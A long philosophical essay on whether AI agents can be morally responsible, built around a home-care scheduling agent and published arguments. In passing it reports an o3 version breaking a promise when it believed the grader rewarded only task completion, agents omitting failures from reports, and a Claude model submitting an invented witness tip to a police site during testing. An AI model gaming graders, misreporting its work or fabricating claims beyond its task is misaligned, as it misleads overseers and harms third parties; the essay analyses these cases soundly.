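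Novelli also considers a program imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which could hold a conversation without having a mind because it stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say. Novelli cites a calculation by Stuart Shieber that the storage capacity of the whole universe would hold only enough replies for about 37 seconds of conversation. Any real machine that talks well must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers.

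Language models now use moral words far better than the 2015 chatbot did, and they do not look up their answers. But the gaming problem undermines Novelli's assumption that a machine's competence would have to come from feelings of its own. A language model can use "remorse" correctly because it learned the word from people who have felt remorse.

He supports the link between feeling and competence with an argument from Karl Popper and John Eccles, who thought that experience must be useful because evolution would otherwise have eliminated it. That may be a good reason to think that feeling and social competence go together in animals. But the argument may not extend to artificial agents, which can learn social competence from human writing. The pooled studies of psychopathy also showed that the link is not very strong in people.

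Novelli's inference would still have some force for a machine that had never been exposed to human language. He describes experiments in which babies as young as three months preferred puppets that helped others over puppets that behaved badly. If an agent grew up in a simulated world without human speech or writing and developed the same preference, we could not explain the preference as copying. We would still have to check whether its training had rewarded it for siding with helpers.

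Véliz predicts that no machine will identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them unless it can feel. If she were right, competent conduct would be excellent evidence of feeling. But language models already identify many of the considerations in a moral case, so either some of them feel or this much competence does not require feeling. The second is more likely, because their training text is enough to explain the competence.

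### Whether the agent means what it says

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases his objection on meaning. If you see a dog in the yard and think "there's a dog in the yard", your thought is about the dog, and it means something to you. If there is no dog, you are mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet calls the first kind of aboutness intrinsic and the second derived. He argues:

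1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. An agent can commit itself only if its thoughts have intrinsic meaning and it can regard its acts as its own.
3. Language models do not meet either condition.
4. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet thinks that a language model never commits itself to anything when it writes, just as a person who injures somebody during an epileptic seizure has not committed himself to anything. A person who deliberately deceives somebody, by contrast, has committed himself to doing so, and others can blame him.

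One of his reasons is that a model produces text by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then picking one, usually partly at random. Keshet is right that random picking is not choosing, but the random step explains little of what the model does. Developers can remove it by having the model always take the most probable word, and the model will still write sensibly. Suppose the warning about insulin raises the probability that the company's agent keeps the eight o'clock visit from 5% to 96%. Random picking explains why the agent still occasionally moves the visit. If anything here deserves to be called choosing, it is the process by which the warning changed that probability.

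Keshet also relies on how models learn. They learn to predict the next word of human-written text, and at each step they see the real preceding words, not their own guesses. He says that models do not pick words in this random way, called sampling, during training, and that the training objective captures regularities in language, not truth.

This describes the first stage of training well. But developers usually train models further by reinforcement, and then neither statement holds. The model learns from its own attempts, and its score can depend on whether a program runs or a sum is right, regardless of what people would typically have written. Keshet extends his argument to newer models that reason before they answer, because they also produce text one word at a time. They do, but that doesn't make his account of how they learned correct.

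The difference matters on some theories of meaning. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reject the view that only conscious beings have states with meanings of their own. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds roughly that an inner state represents something if it carries information about it and the system uses that information to perform its function. That function can come from evolution or from learning by feedback. Suppose reinforcement on simulated rounds had taught the company's agent to get medicines to patients on time, and one of its inner states tracked whether a patient depended on a nurse. On Shea's theory, that state would be about the patient's dependence whether or not anyone interpreted it. If the state was wrong, the agent, unlike the thermometer, would have made a mistake.

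This does not show that the agent means what it says. Predicting text is also learning by feedback, so a model trained just to do that may have states that are only about what people write. Reinforcement gives a model whatever function the grader rewarded. The late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded only finishing the task. When it said it would not use the tool, it may have meant something closer to "this is the answer that scores well" than to a promise.

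In an appendix, Keshet answers four objections. One draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so lets us predict what it will do. Keshet replies that the usefulness of treating a system this way does not give it beliefs that mean anything to it. This is a fair reply to anyone who would decide whether a system has beliefs by whether it is useful to say so.

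Keshet's reply to functionalism is less convincing. Functionalists say that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a machine could have one if it were organised the right way. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists care about what happens between the inputs and outputs, so this answer works better against someone who looks only at behaviour. Otherwise he repeats that meaning and ownership are missing, which a functionalist would deny.

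Some, like Fischer and Ravizza, ask only that an agent respond to reasons. Keshet replies that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. But those correlations might make the model respond to reasons, and matched cases can show whether they do.

The last objection is that models can reason about morality. Keshet replies that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another defend breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. The company could test this claim by showing its agent both statements, asking which it stands by, and seeing whether the agent then keeps a promise that it would otherwise have broken. Many models might fail, given how much a change of wording affects their answers, but Keshet does not show that every model must.

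Conduct therefore remains relevant despite Keshet's objection. An agent's conduct shows directly whether it sticks to its commitments and answers for them. A tester should also know how the agent's developers trained it in order to judge what its words mean to it.

### Knowing that the act is one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that most people's reluctance to hold machines responsible comes from somewhere else. They reconstruct it roughly like this:

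1. An agent is responsible for an act only if it is aware of the act as something that it is doing itself.
2. This awareness requires a special, first-person kind of thought.
3. First-person thought requires consciousness.
4. Artificial systems are not conscious.
5. So artificial systems are not responsible for what they do.

They accept the need for first-person awareness and illustrate it with a story. During a pandemic, the health authorities hand out a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. Marta takes it, looks in the mirror and sees no change, because the light in her room has just shifted. She goes to the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19," but Marta does not realise that he means her. She knows that somebody called Marta is doing something wrong, and she may even disapprove. But she is not to blame until she can think,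 "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19."

Giving a machine a name or a label for itself doesn't solve the problem. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, could share a room and each have a complete description of it, including the facts that C3PO is describing events aloud and R2D2 is beeping. Neither could work out from the description which robot it is. A book could contain all the facts about right and wrong, or about the consequences of an act, but neither robot could learn from a book which of the two it is.

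A person in that room would know at once who she was, and some philosophers are tempted to explain first-person thought by conscious experience. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that this conclusion does not strictly follow, and that it would explain something mysterious by something even more mysterious. In Sebastián's rival theory, the most basic first-person states get their character from their role in self-maintenance, the way living things keep themselves going. Other philosophers deny that first-person thoughts are a special kind of thought, and if they are right, this reason for excluding machines disappears. Since none of these theories has won general agreement, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave the question open.

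The company can still test whether its agent uses information about itself as people do. Suppose it runs seventeen copies and sends them all the same notice, saying that one copy has been moving insulin visits to the afternoon and describing the rounds without naming the copy. The copy responsible should recognise its own work from its log, restore the visits to their original times and write to the families. The other sixteen should carry on as before. If all seventeen apologised, they would have understood the notice but not which copy it described.

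How much a correct response would prove depends on the theory of first-person thought. If first-person thoughts are those that guide an agent's conduct in this way, a correct response would be strong evidence that the agent has them. If they also require conscious experience, the response would be only as good as the evidence that the agent is conscious. The agent's use of the word "I" proves nothing, since the word is everywhere in its training text.

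A company keeps its agent running, and the agent does little to maintain itself. On Sebastián's theory, an agent that worked to keep itself in existence might come closer to first-person awareness, and so to responsibility, but most developers try not to build such an agent.

### Who supplied the agent's rules and values

The remaining objection concerns the agent's past. A mousetrap follows a simple rule, to snap shut when something presses the trigger. People supplied the rule, so they are responsible for what the trap does. Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, generalises from this case:

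1. An agent deserves praise or blame only if outside humans did not supply all of its rules and all of the mechanisms that supply those rules.
2. Outside humans supply both for every machine that we can foresee building.
3. So none of these machines is responsible for what it does, and the humans bear all the responsibility.

Hew argues that a machine can change its own rules by learning and still not be a moral agent. Something supplied the learning program, and something supplied that in turn. If every such chain ends with an outside human, the machine is not a moral agent. To be one, it would have to rewrite the mechanisms that produce its rules, so that the chain led back to the machine itself. In 2014 Hew judged this to be beyond any foreseeable technology, but did not say it was impossible.

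Hew says that adults pass this test because an adult in her right mind helps supply her own rules. But she revises those rules using abilities that she got from her genes and her upbringing. Either revising one's rules is enough, in which case a machine that does it should pass too, or one must also have supplied the ability to revise them, in which case the adult fails along with the machine. Hew also assumes that responsibility must go either to the machine or to its makers, but blame can usually be shared. If a father brings up his son to steal and the son is still stealing at forty, both are to blame.

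Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, a paper from 2016, have a better answer to the comparison with upbringing. They grant the robot everything that the other objections say is missing, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They then argue:

1. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous if its conduct comes from values that something like brainwashing gave it and that it cannot give up.
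3. Engineers give a robot its basic goals in such a way, and the robot cannot give them up.
4. So the robot is not responsible for what it does.

The comparison with brainwashing comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works all day, loves it, and approves of her values when she reflects on them. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they now think and act alike.

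Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing shape people, but argue that the kind of shaping matters. In their example, a tyrannical soldier's son absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing he begins to have doubts, goes through a crisis, and ends up as a peace activist. His upbringing left him able to give up the values it had taught him. They doubt that a robot could do the same, because even a robot that learns needs a starting goal, such as a score to maximise, and would do nothing without one.

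Hakli and Mäkelä returned to the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They added that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible as members of a team with humans either. On this view, the company could not put any of the blame for the insulin case on its agent.

If their argument works, conduct is irrelevant, because the agent's history would exclude it from moral responsibility even if it had every capacity that conduct might reveal. The daughter would only need to ask how the company got its agent.

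But if fixed starting goals ruled out responsibility, people would not be responsible either. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of an agent's fixed values need not be another agent, so it could be evolution, which gave us an aversion to pain and a wish for affection that none of us chose and hardly anyone can give up. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that modest independence from its designers is enough for a machine to be responsible. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility.

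The claim about scores also fits large language models poorly. During reinforcement learning, a grader outside the model assigns the score, and after training the model may not be aiming at a score. Some models may have learned to seek one, but a tester has to check for this.

The remaining question is whether an agent can give up a value when it meets good reasons against it, and its conduct does show this. The company gave its agent the target of reducing driving time. Suppose the agent came to see that the target was endangering patients, told the manager so, and asked him to change it, even though every day it met the target counted as a success. It would be doing on a small scale what the mercenary did. An agent that could explain perfectly well what was wrong with the target, but never gave it less weight, would be harder to tell apart from Beth.

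Beth's history still matters, because the company can do to its agent what the dean did to her. If engineers rewrite the agent's priorities one night, the daughter learns mainly about the engineers from its conduct the next morning. Her father might be just as safe as if the agent had changed its mind after reading her letter, but only a change of mind like that would be a reason to give the agent credit.

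## The objection that responsibility is a standing among people

Even if the nursing company's agent had everything its critics have asked for so far, including feelings, words that mean something to it and values it could give up, some philosophers would still deny that it was responsible, because they think responsibility is a position that an agent holds among others. On this view, being responsible is like being a magistrate. A woman may know the law thoroughly and judge wisely, but she cannot fine anybody until other people appoint her.

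### Keeping score

The philosopher Robert Brandom gave an influential account of such a position in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He holds that anyone who makes an assertion takes on a commitment. If the manager tells the daughter that a nurse will come at eight, she may rely on it, repeat it to her father and ask the manager how he knows. If he was only guessing, he was not entitled to say it, and she will trust him less next time. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, because each person keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they can justify it. The manager keeps score too, so if the daughter says nobody phoned her and the records show a ten-minute call, he can ask her to take it back.

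Brandom was writing about language, but the idea extends easily to moral responsibility. A responsible agent would take part in this practice, so that others could demand its reasons, it could demand theirs, and it would lose something when its own reasons were bad.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when a person talks to a large language model, only the person keeps score. Three conditions define the difference:

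1. Only people decide whether what the model writes is correct.
2. Only people are accountable for what follows from it.
3. What the model writes counts for something only if people take it up.

So a model that produces a wrong statement has not made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything. Better models would not change this, though they would make it easier to forget. When the company's agent writes that it should have kept the visit at eight, its letter is an apology only if people treat it as one.

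Fenoglio calls the criterion for undertaking a commitment "not behavioral but positional". An agent must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction it, and in which it bears the consequences when they stop accepting its word. Fenoglio says the criterion is deliberately one that no behaviour could meet. If Fenoglio is right, the company's two years of testing could not have shown that an agent meets it.

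The argument rests on the problem Wittgenstein and Kripke raised, that a person's answers always fit more than one rule. Fenoglio concludes that correctness exists only within a shared practice. But nurses correct the plans of the company's agent and families dispute its letters, and we cannot tell from the problem about rules whether these exchanges amount to a shared practice.

Even if responsibility is a standing among people, conduct can still be evidence that someone has it. We usually find out whether a stranger takes part in the practice of giving reasons by talking to her. Similarly, passing sentence in court doesn't make someone a magistrate, but anyone who regularly sees her do it has good reason to think she is one.

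### Whether long inclusion could confer the standing

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a position in the practice, and rules out only that a machine could gain one by its own efforts. This is a large concession, because it means people could change the three conditions.

Suppose the company tries this for ten years. Any family may challenge the agent's decisions, and the agent must reply within a day. If its reasons are bad, it loses the right to move that kind of visit until it earns that right back. The agent can also challenge people, so a nurse who records a visit she never made has to answer its questions. Behdadi and Munthe ask how far we should include machines in our practices, and this would be an unusually thorough experiment on that question.

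Inclusion alone would not make an agent responsible. Rabbit Hash, Kentucky, has elected several dogs as mayor, but none became answerable for the roads, because a dog cannot explain itself. Parents can hold a small child to a promise before she understands it, but only because, as in McGeer's account of blame, doing so helps her come to understand. Inclusion can therefore confer the standing only on an agent that can do its part, and the company would need tests of conduct to find out whether its agent can.

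A practice can also wrongly exclude people. Courts in the American slave states punished enslaved people for crimes but refused to hear their testimony against white people. Enslaved people were able to testify, and the courts wronged them by not listening. Artificial agents may have no comparable claim. But if a practice can wrongly exclude someone, we cannot decide who belongs in it only by looking at who is included now, and what the excluded can do is part of the evidence.

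Even after ten years, the daughter would have nobody to write to if the company switched off its agent. A human planner who loses his job still owes her an explanation, and she can write to him at home. A law could require the company to keep a working copy of the agent, with its records, until every complaint was settled. Fenoglio leaves room for future institutions of this kind.

### Whether anyone could punish it

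An older objection concerns only the sanctions in Fenoglio's criterion. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons that we can hold responsible only those we could punish, and that we could not punish a machine because it cannot suffer. Danaher, whose later theory is much more generous to robots, made a related argument in 2016. When a robot does serious harm, people will want somebody to suffer for it, but the robot may be incapable of deserving this and its makers may have done nothing wrong. He called this a retribution gap. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reports that Danaher feared the public would lose trust in the law if the law could not satisfy this wish.

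Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, largely agree that blame could not harm a machine. They think blame harms someone only if it causes a bad experience, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest or makes the person's life worse. Present systems probably have no experiences, and it is unclear what their interests or quality of life would be. These systems may have desires, but there is no reason to assume that blame frustrates them as it does most people's.

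Responsibility does not seem to require that the agent can actually be punished. A man who poisons his neighbour and dies that night is responsible, though nobody can punish him. Sparrow could reply that the poisoner was at least the kind of being that punishment can hurt, in which case responsibility would require that an agent has something to lose.

Perhaps an artificial agent could have something to lose. Altehenger and Menges quote a proposal by List that assets or insurance should back AI systems, so that they can pay fines and compensation. The daughter would get her money, but if the company refilled the fund each year, the company would bear the loss. The agent could also lose its permission to move visits, which would frustrate any desire it had to move them. However, its developers largely decide what it wants. They could make it indifferent to every penalty, or make it dread a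 mild rebuke. The daughter would have little reason to care about a penalty if the developers could decide whether it bothered the agent.

This objection applies mainly to accountability, since attributability and answerability do not depend on whether anybody could make the agent suffer.

### What else blame is for

Altehenger and Menges do not think it matters much that we cannot punish machines, because they see nothing good in a guilty person's suffering. They ask what else blame does for us, and whether blaming an AI system could do the same.

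Blaming a system can change its behaviour if it learns from criticism. Blame can also start a conversation about what was wrong with an act. In 2024 Altehenger and Menges doubted that anyone could have this conversation with the AI systems of the time, which could not explain or justify their decisions. But they pointed out that people also discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders and Nazis, which helps the living understand what was wrong. Language models are now much better at discussing their conduct, though the reasons they give may not be the ones they acted on.

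Protest can serve a purpose even when its target cannot understand it. Suppose a self-driving car puts getting its passengers home quickly above pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who condemns it is standing up for herself. She also shows bystanders which rules she accepts and whose side she is on. If a robot waiter served white customers first, other diners might want to object for the same reason.

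Finally, people use blame to manage relationships. Altehenger and Menges borrow this idea from the philosopher Tim Scanlon and illustrate it with Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If Stevens drew up careless staff plans, his employer might give the job to somebody else. Similarly, if an AI system that had replaced Stevens neglected the staff plan to search for bargains, its users would stop relying on it. Donors who gave less to Greenpeace after one of its activists injured two spectators at a football match would likewise be changing their relationship with an organisation.

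Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh, but they say this does not settle whether any AI system is blameworthy. We can learn nothing about the machine from their best examples, because if protest and signalling do not require the target to understand anything, they would be as useful against a very simple program as against a moral agent. Dead slaveholders also differ from the car because they were responsible when they acted, and this is part of what we are saying when we condemn them.

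They also argue that wrongly blaming a machine is less troubling than wrongly blaming a person, because it does the machine no harm. If the agent loses nothing when the daughter blames it, she has not wronged it, so her blame is easier to justify. But she has also imposed no sanction on it, which makes accountability harder to establish.

Blaming the machine could still harm the daughter by letting the manager escape notice. Altehenger and Menges accept that this is sometimes reason enough to blame only the people involved. They add that sometimes nobody else is to blame, and that a victim may need support when the real culprit is absent. A nurse who finds the patient unconscious might well curse the scheduling agent in front of his daughter, and nobody should mind. It would be different if the company quoted the nurse in its reply to the complaint, because that could draw attention away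 from the manager.

### Accountability without blame

Gogoshin argues that the worry about whom to blame is misplaced, because blame often fails to do what we want, and that what matters is preventing and repairing harm. This goes further than Gogoshin's earlier claim that a robot that reliably followed moral norms could count as responsible. The argument depends on the assumption that AI systems cannot deserve blame in the traditional sense.

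The main examples come from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In Toyota's early years, managers blamed individual workers for mistakes on the assembly line and fired them. Workers hid their mistakes, so small faults became large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. Toyota later began to treat reports of mistakes as useful and to look for causes in the whole process, and it became known for reliability. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change. Other things at Toyota surely changed in the same years, so we can't tell from this example how much of the improvement came from giving up blame.

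The idea also suits AI agents, because an agent whose training penalises every admitted failure has a reason to leave failures out of its reports. In OpenAI's experiment with confessions, nothing the model admitted could reduce its reward, which gave it the same protection that Toyota gave its workers.

Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in a system should take control of it before anyone uses it. They would need to know what it does and how often it fails, and agree to its use. Their agreement should depend on how necessary the system's job is and whether it serves the public. In the home-care case, patients, families and nurses would see the agent's error rates and decide together which visits it may move. They would then share responsibility for mistakes and try to learn from them.

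Sharing responsibility within a group might well have kept the insulin visit at eight. It does less for the daughter after the harm, because perhaps nobody in the group will think that he in particular should write to her. The group should therefore decide in advance who will answer complaints, as well as which visits the agent may move.

### What people do when a machine causes harm

If responsibility depends on our practices, it seems relevant that many people are willing to blame machines. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, recruited 614 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed an attention check and did not rush. Each read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who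 can take his own decisions", and he either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either the season was dry and many people fell seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

Participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings depended most on whether he knew about the pollution. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the kind of agent for about 4%. Participants judged the robot's action to be as wrong as the human's, and were about equally willing to say that the robot and the human knew what they were doing. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wording, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, participants did not prefer it for the robot.

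The robot did get less blame than the human or the company when people fell ill. It even got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. This difference was just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and just short of significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when somebody has suffered, people look harder for a human who is really responsible. They also warn that if robots learned from our blame, this pattern could teach them to prefer the more harmful outcome.

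Other studies have had mixed results. Stuart and Kneer could not confirm an earlier finding by Bertram Malle and colleagues that people blame robots more than humans for certain costly decisions. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2025) found that people blamed the user of a self-driving car less than they blamed a human driver for the same harm. Participants put more of the blame on the manufacturer and its executives as the human became less involved.

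None of this is good evidence that a machine is responsible. Participants were told that the robot made its own decisions and whether it knew about the pollution, so they didn't have to judge either. With a real agent, these are among the hardest things to find out. Communities can also blame the wrong kind of thing, as when a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow hanged in 1386 for killing a child. And if readiness to blame determined who was responsible, Stuart and Kneer's robot would be less responsible when it made many people ill than when it did no harm, which cannot be right.

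Brandom's view is consistent with this. A practice of demanding and giving reasons needs someone who can reply, and a survey participant who gives Jarvis a blame rating of 5 has not asked Jarvis for reasons. Stuart and Kneer say that their results do not settle whether machines are proper targets of blame.

The blame may still be useful evidence about people. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, discuss a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm wrongly refused care that doctors had approved. They also alleged that the company knew about an error rate of 90% and counted on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park think that AI systems cannot be responsible, but that complaints about them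 show where an organisation has failed:

- Complaints from people who do not understand how the system works suggest that somebody should have explained it.
- Complaints from people who could not overrule it suggest that the organisation gave it too much authority.
- Complaints that it did something unacceptable suggest that its design or use broke a norm people share.

If a nurse told the daughter, "I saw the warning, but the system wouldn't let me change the time," the company should look at who took that power away from the nurses.

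### A false tip in Philadelphia

A 2026 case shows who people make demands of when the harm is real. On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked for information about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model filled in the page's form, wrote "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to remember somebody near the scene who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect.

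The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then.

The police described the tip as the AI system's act when they said it was serious for such a system to present invented information as if it came from a witness. But they directed all their demands to people. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that "the company must strengthen its safeguards" and that the delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it had ended the automated test and added a check to future ones.

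For the model to answer for this instead, it would have needed, among other things, to know what it was doing. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and doing anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, it may not have known that it was giving the police false evidence about a murder. It might still have been careless, since a person who typed the same words into a police website would have little excuse.

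The model would also have needed some way to notice the mistake and report it. Telling its testers the same night could have cut the delay to hours. By October, the copy that sent the tip had long finished its task, and a new copy would have known about the tip only from the transcript. Finally, the police would have had to be willing to accept an answer from the model and do something about a bad one.

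Even then, the model could not have answered for the last nine days of delay, because Anthropic already knew. The police complained about how the company supervised its tests and how quickly it owned up, neither of which the model decided.

The case fits Fenoglio's description of the current situation, but a small model that probably misunderstood its task is weak evidence about how people should treat an agent with a long and excellent record. Institutions are also not moving towards letting such agents answer for themselves. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that American officials have begun to require AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents. That makes sense while nobody knows whether the models could answer for themselves, and it gives the police a company to contact.

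### Deciding without being certain

Whoever handles the daughter's complaint cannot wait for philosophers to agree. The following rule illustrates one way to decide. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is responsible, *B* the benefit of treating it as responsible if it is, and *H* the harm of doing so if it isn't. The expected benefit is *p* × *B* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. The expected benefit is larger when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*), so under this rule the company should ascribe responsibility only above that probability.

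The probability threshold for treating the agent as responsible depends on what the company plans to do. For example, it might ask both the agent and the manager for their reasons. If the agent is responsible, the daughter learns what influenced its decision and can object. If it isn't, someone loses an afternoon to guesses that sound convincing. If the gain and the loss are equal in size, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

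The company might instead let the agent answer in the manager's place. If the agent turns out not to be responsible, the daughter has nobody to hold to account and the company has less reason to supervise the agent's planning. If this harm is 19 times the benefit of letting a responsible agent answer, the probability that the agent is responsible must exceed 19/(1 + 19), or 95%, for the arrangement to be worthwhile.

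An agent that had passed ten good independent tests, with the 91% probability calculated earlier, would qualify for the first arrangement but not the second. An agent that had passed ten weak ones would have a probability of 1.6% and qualify for neither, though engineers could still question it to find the fault, as they would read a log, without treating it as responsible.

One more good test would raise the first agent from 91% to just over 95%, but the company should not assume that 95% is enough. Somebody who thought the harm was 99 times the benefit would want 99%. More importantly, if the manager set a reckless target, he should answer for it even if the agent is certainly responsible too.

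The rule can also take Fenoglio's objection into account. Suppose the manager thinks there is an even chance that an agent outside our practices cannot be responsible, however well it behaves. He should then halve 91% to about 46%, which is below the threshold for asking the agent for its reasons. But asking for reasons is also how people begin to bring somebody into the practice. Parents ask a three-year-old why she hit her brother long before they are sure she can tell them. If this added benefit made the total benefit of asking one and a half times the cost, the threshold would fall to 40% and he should ask.
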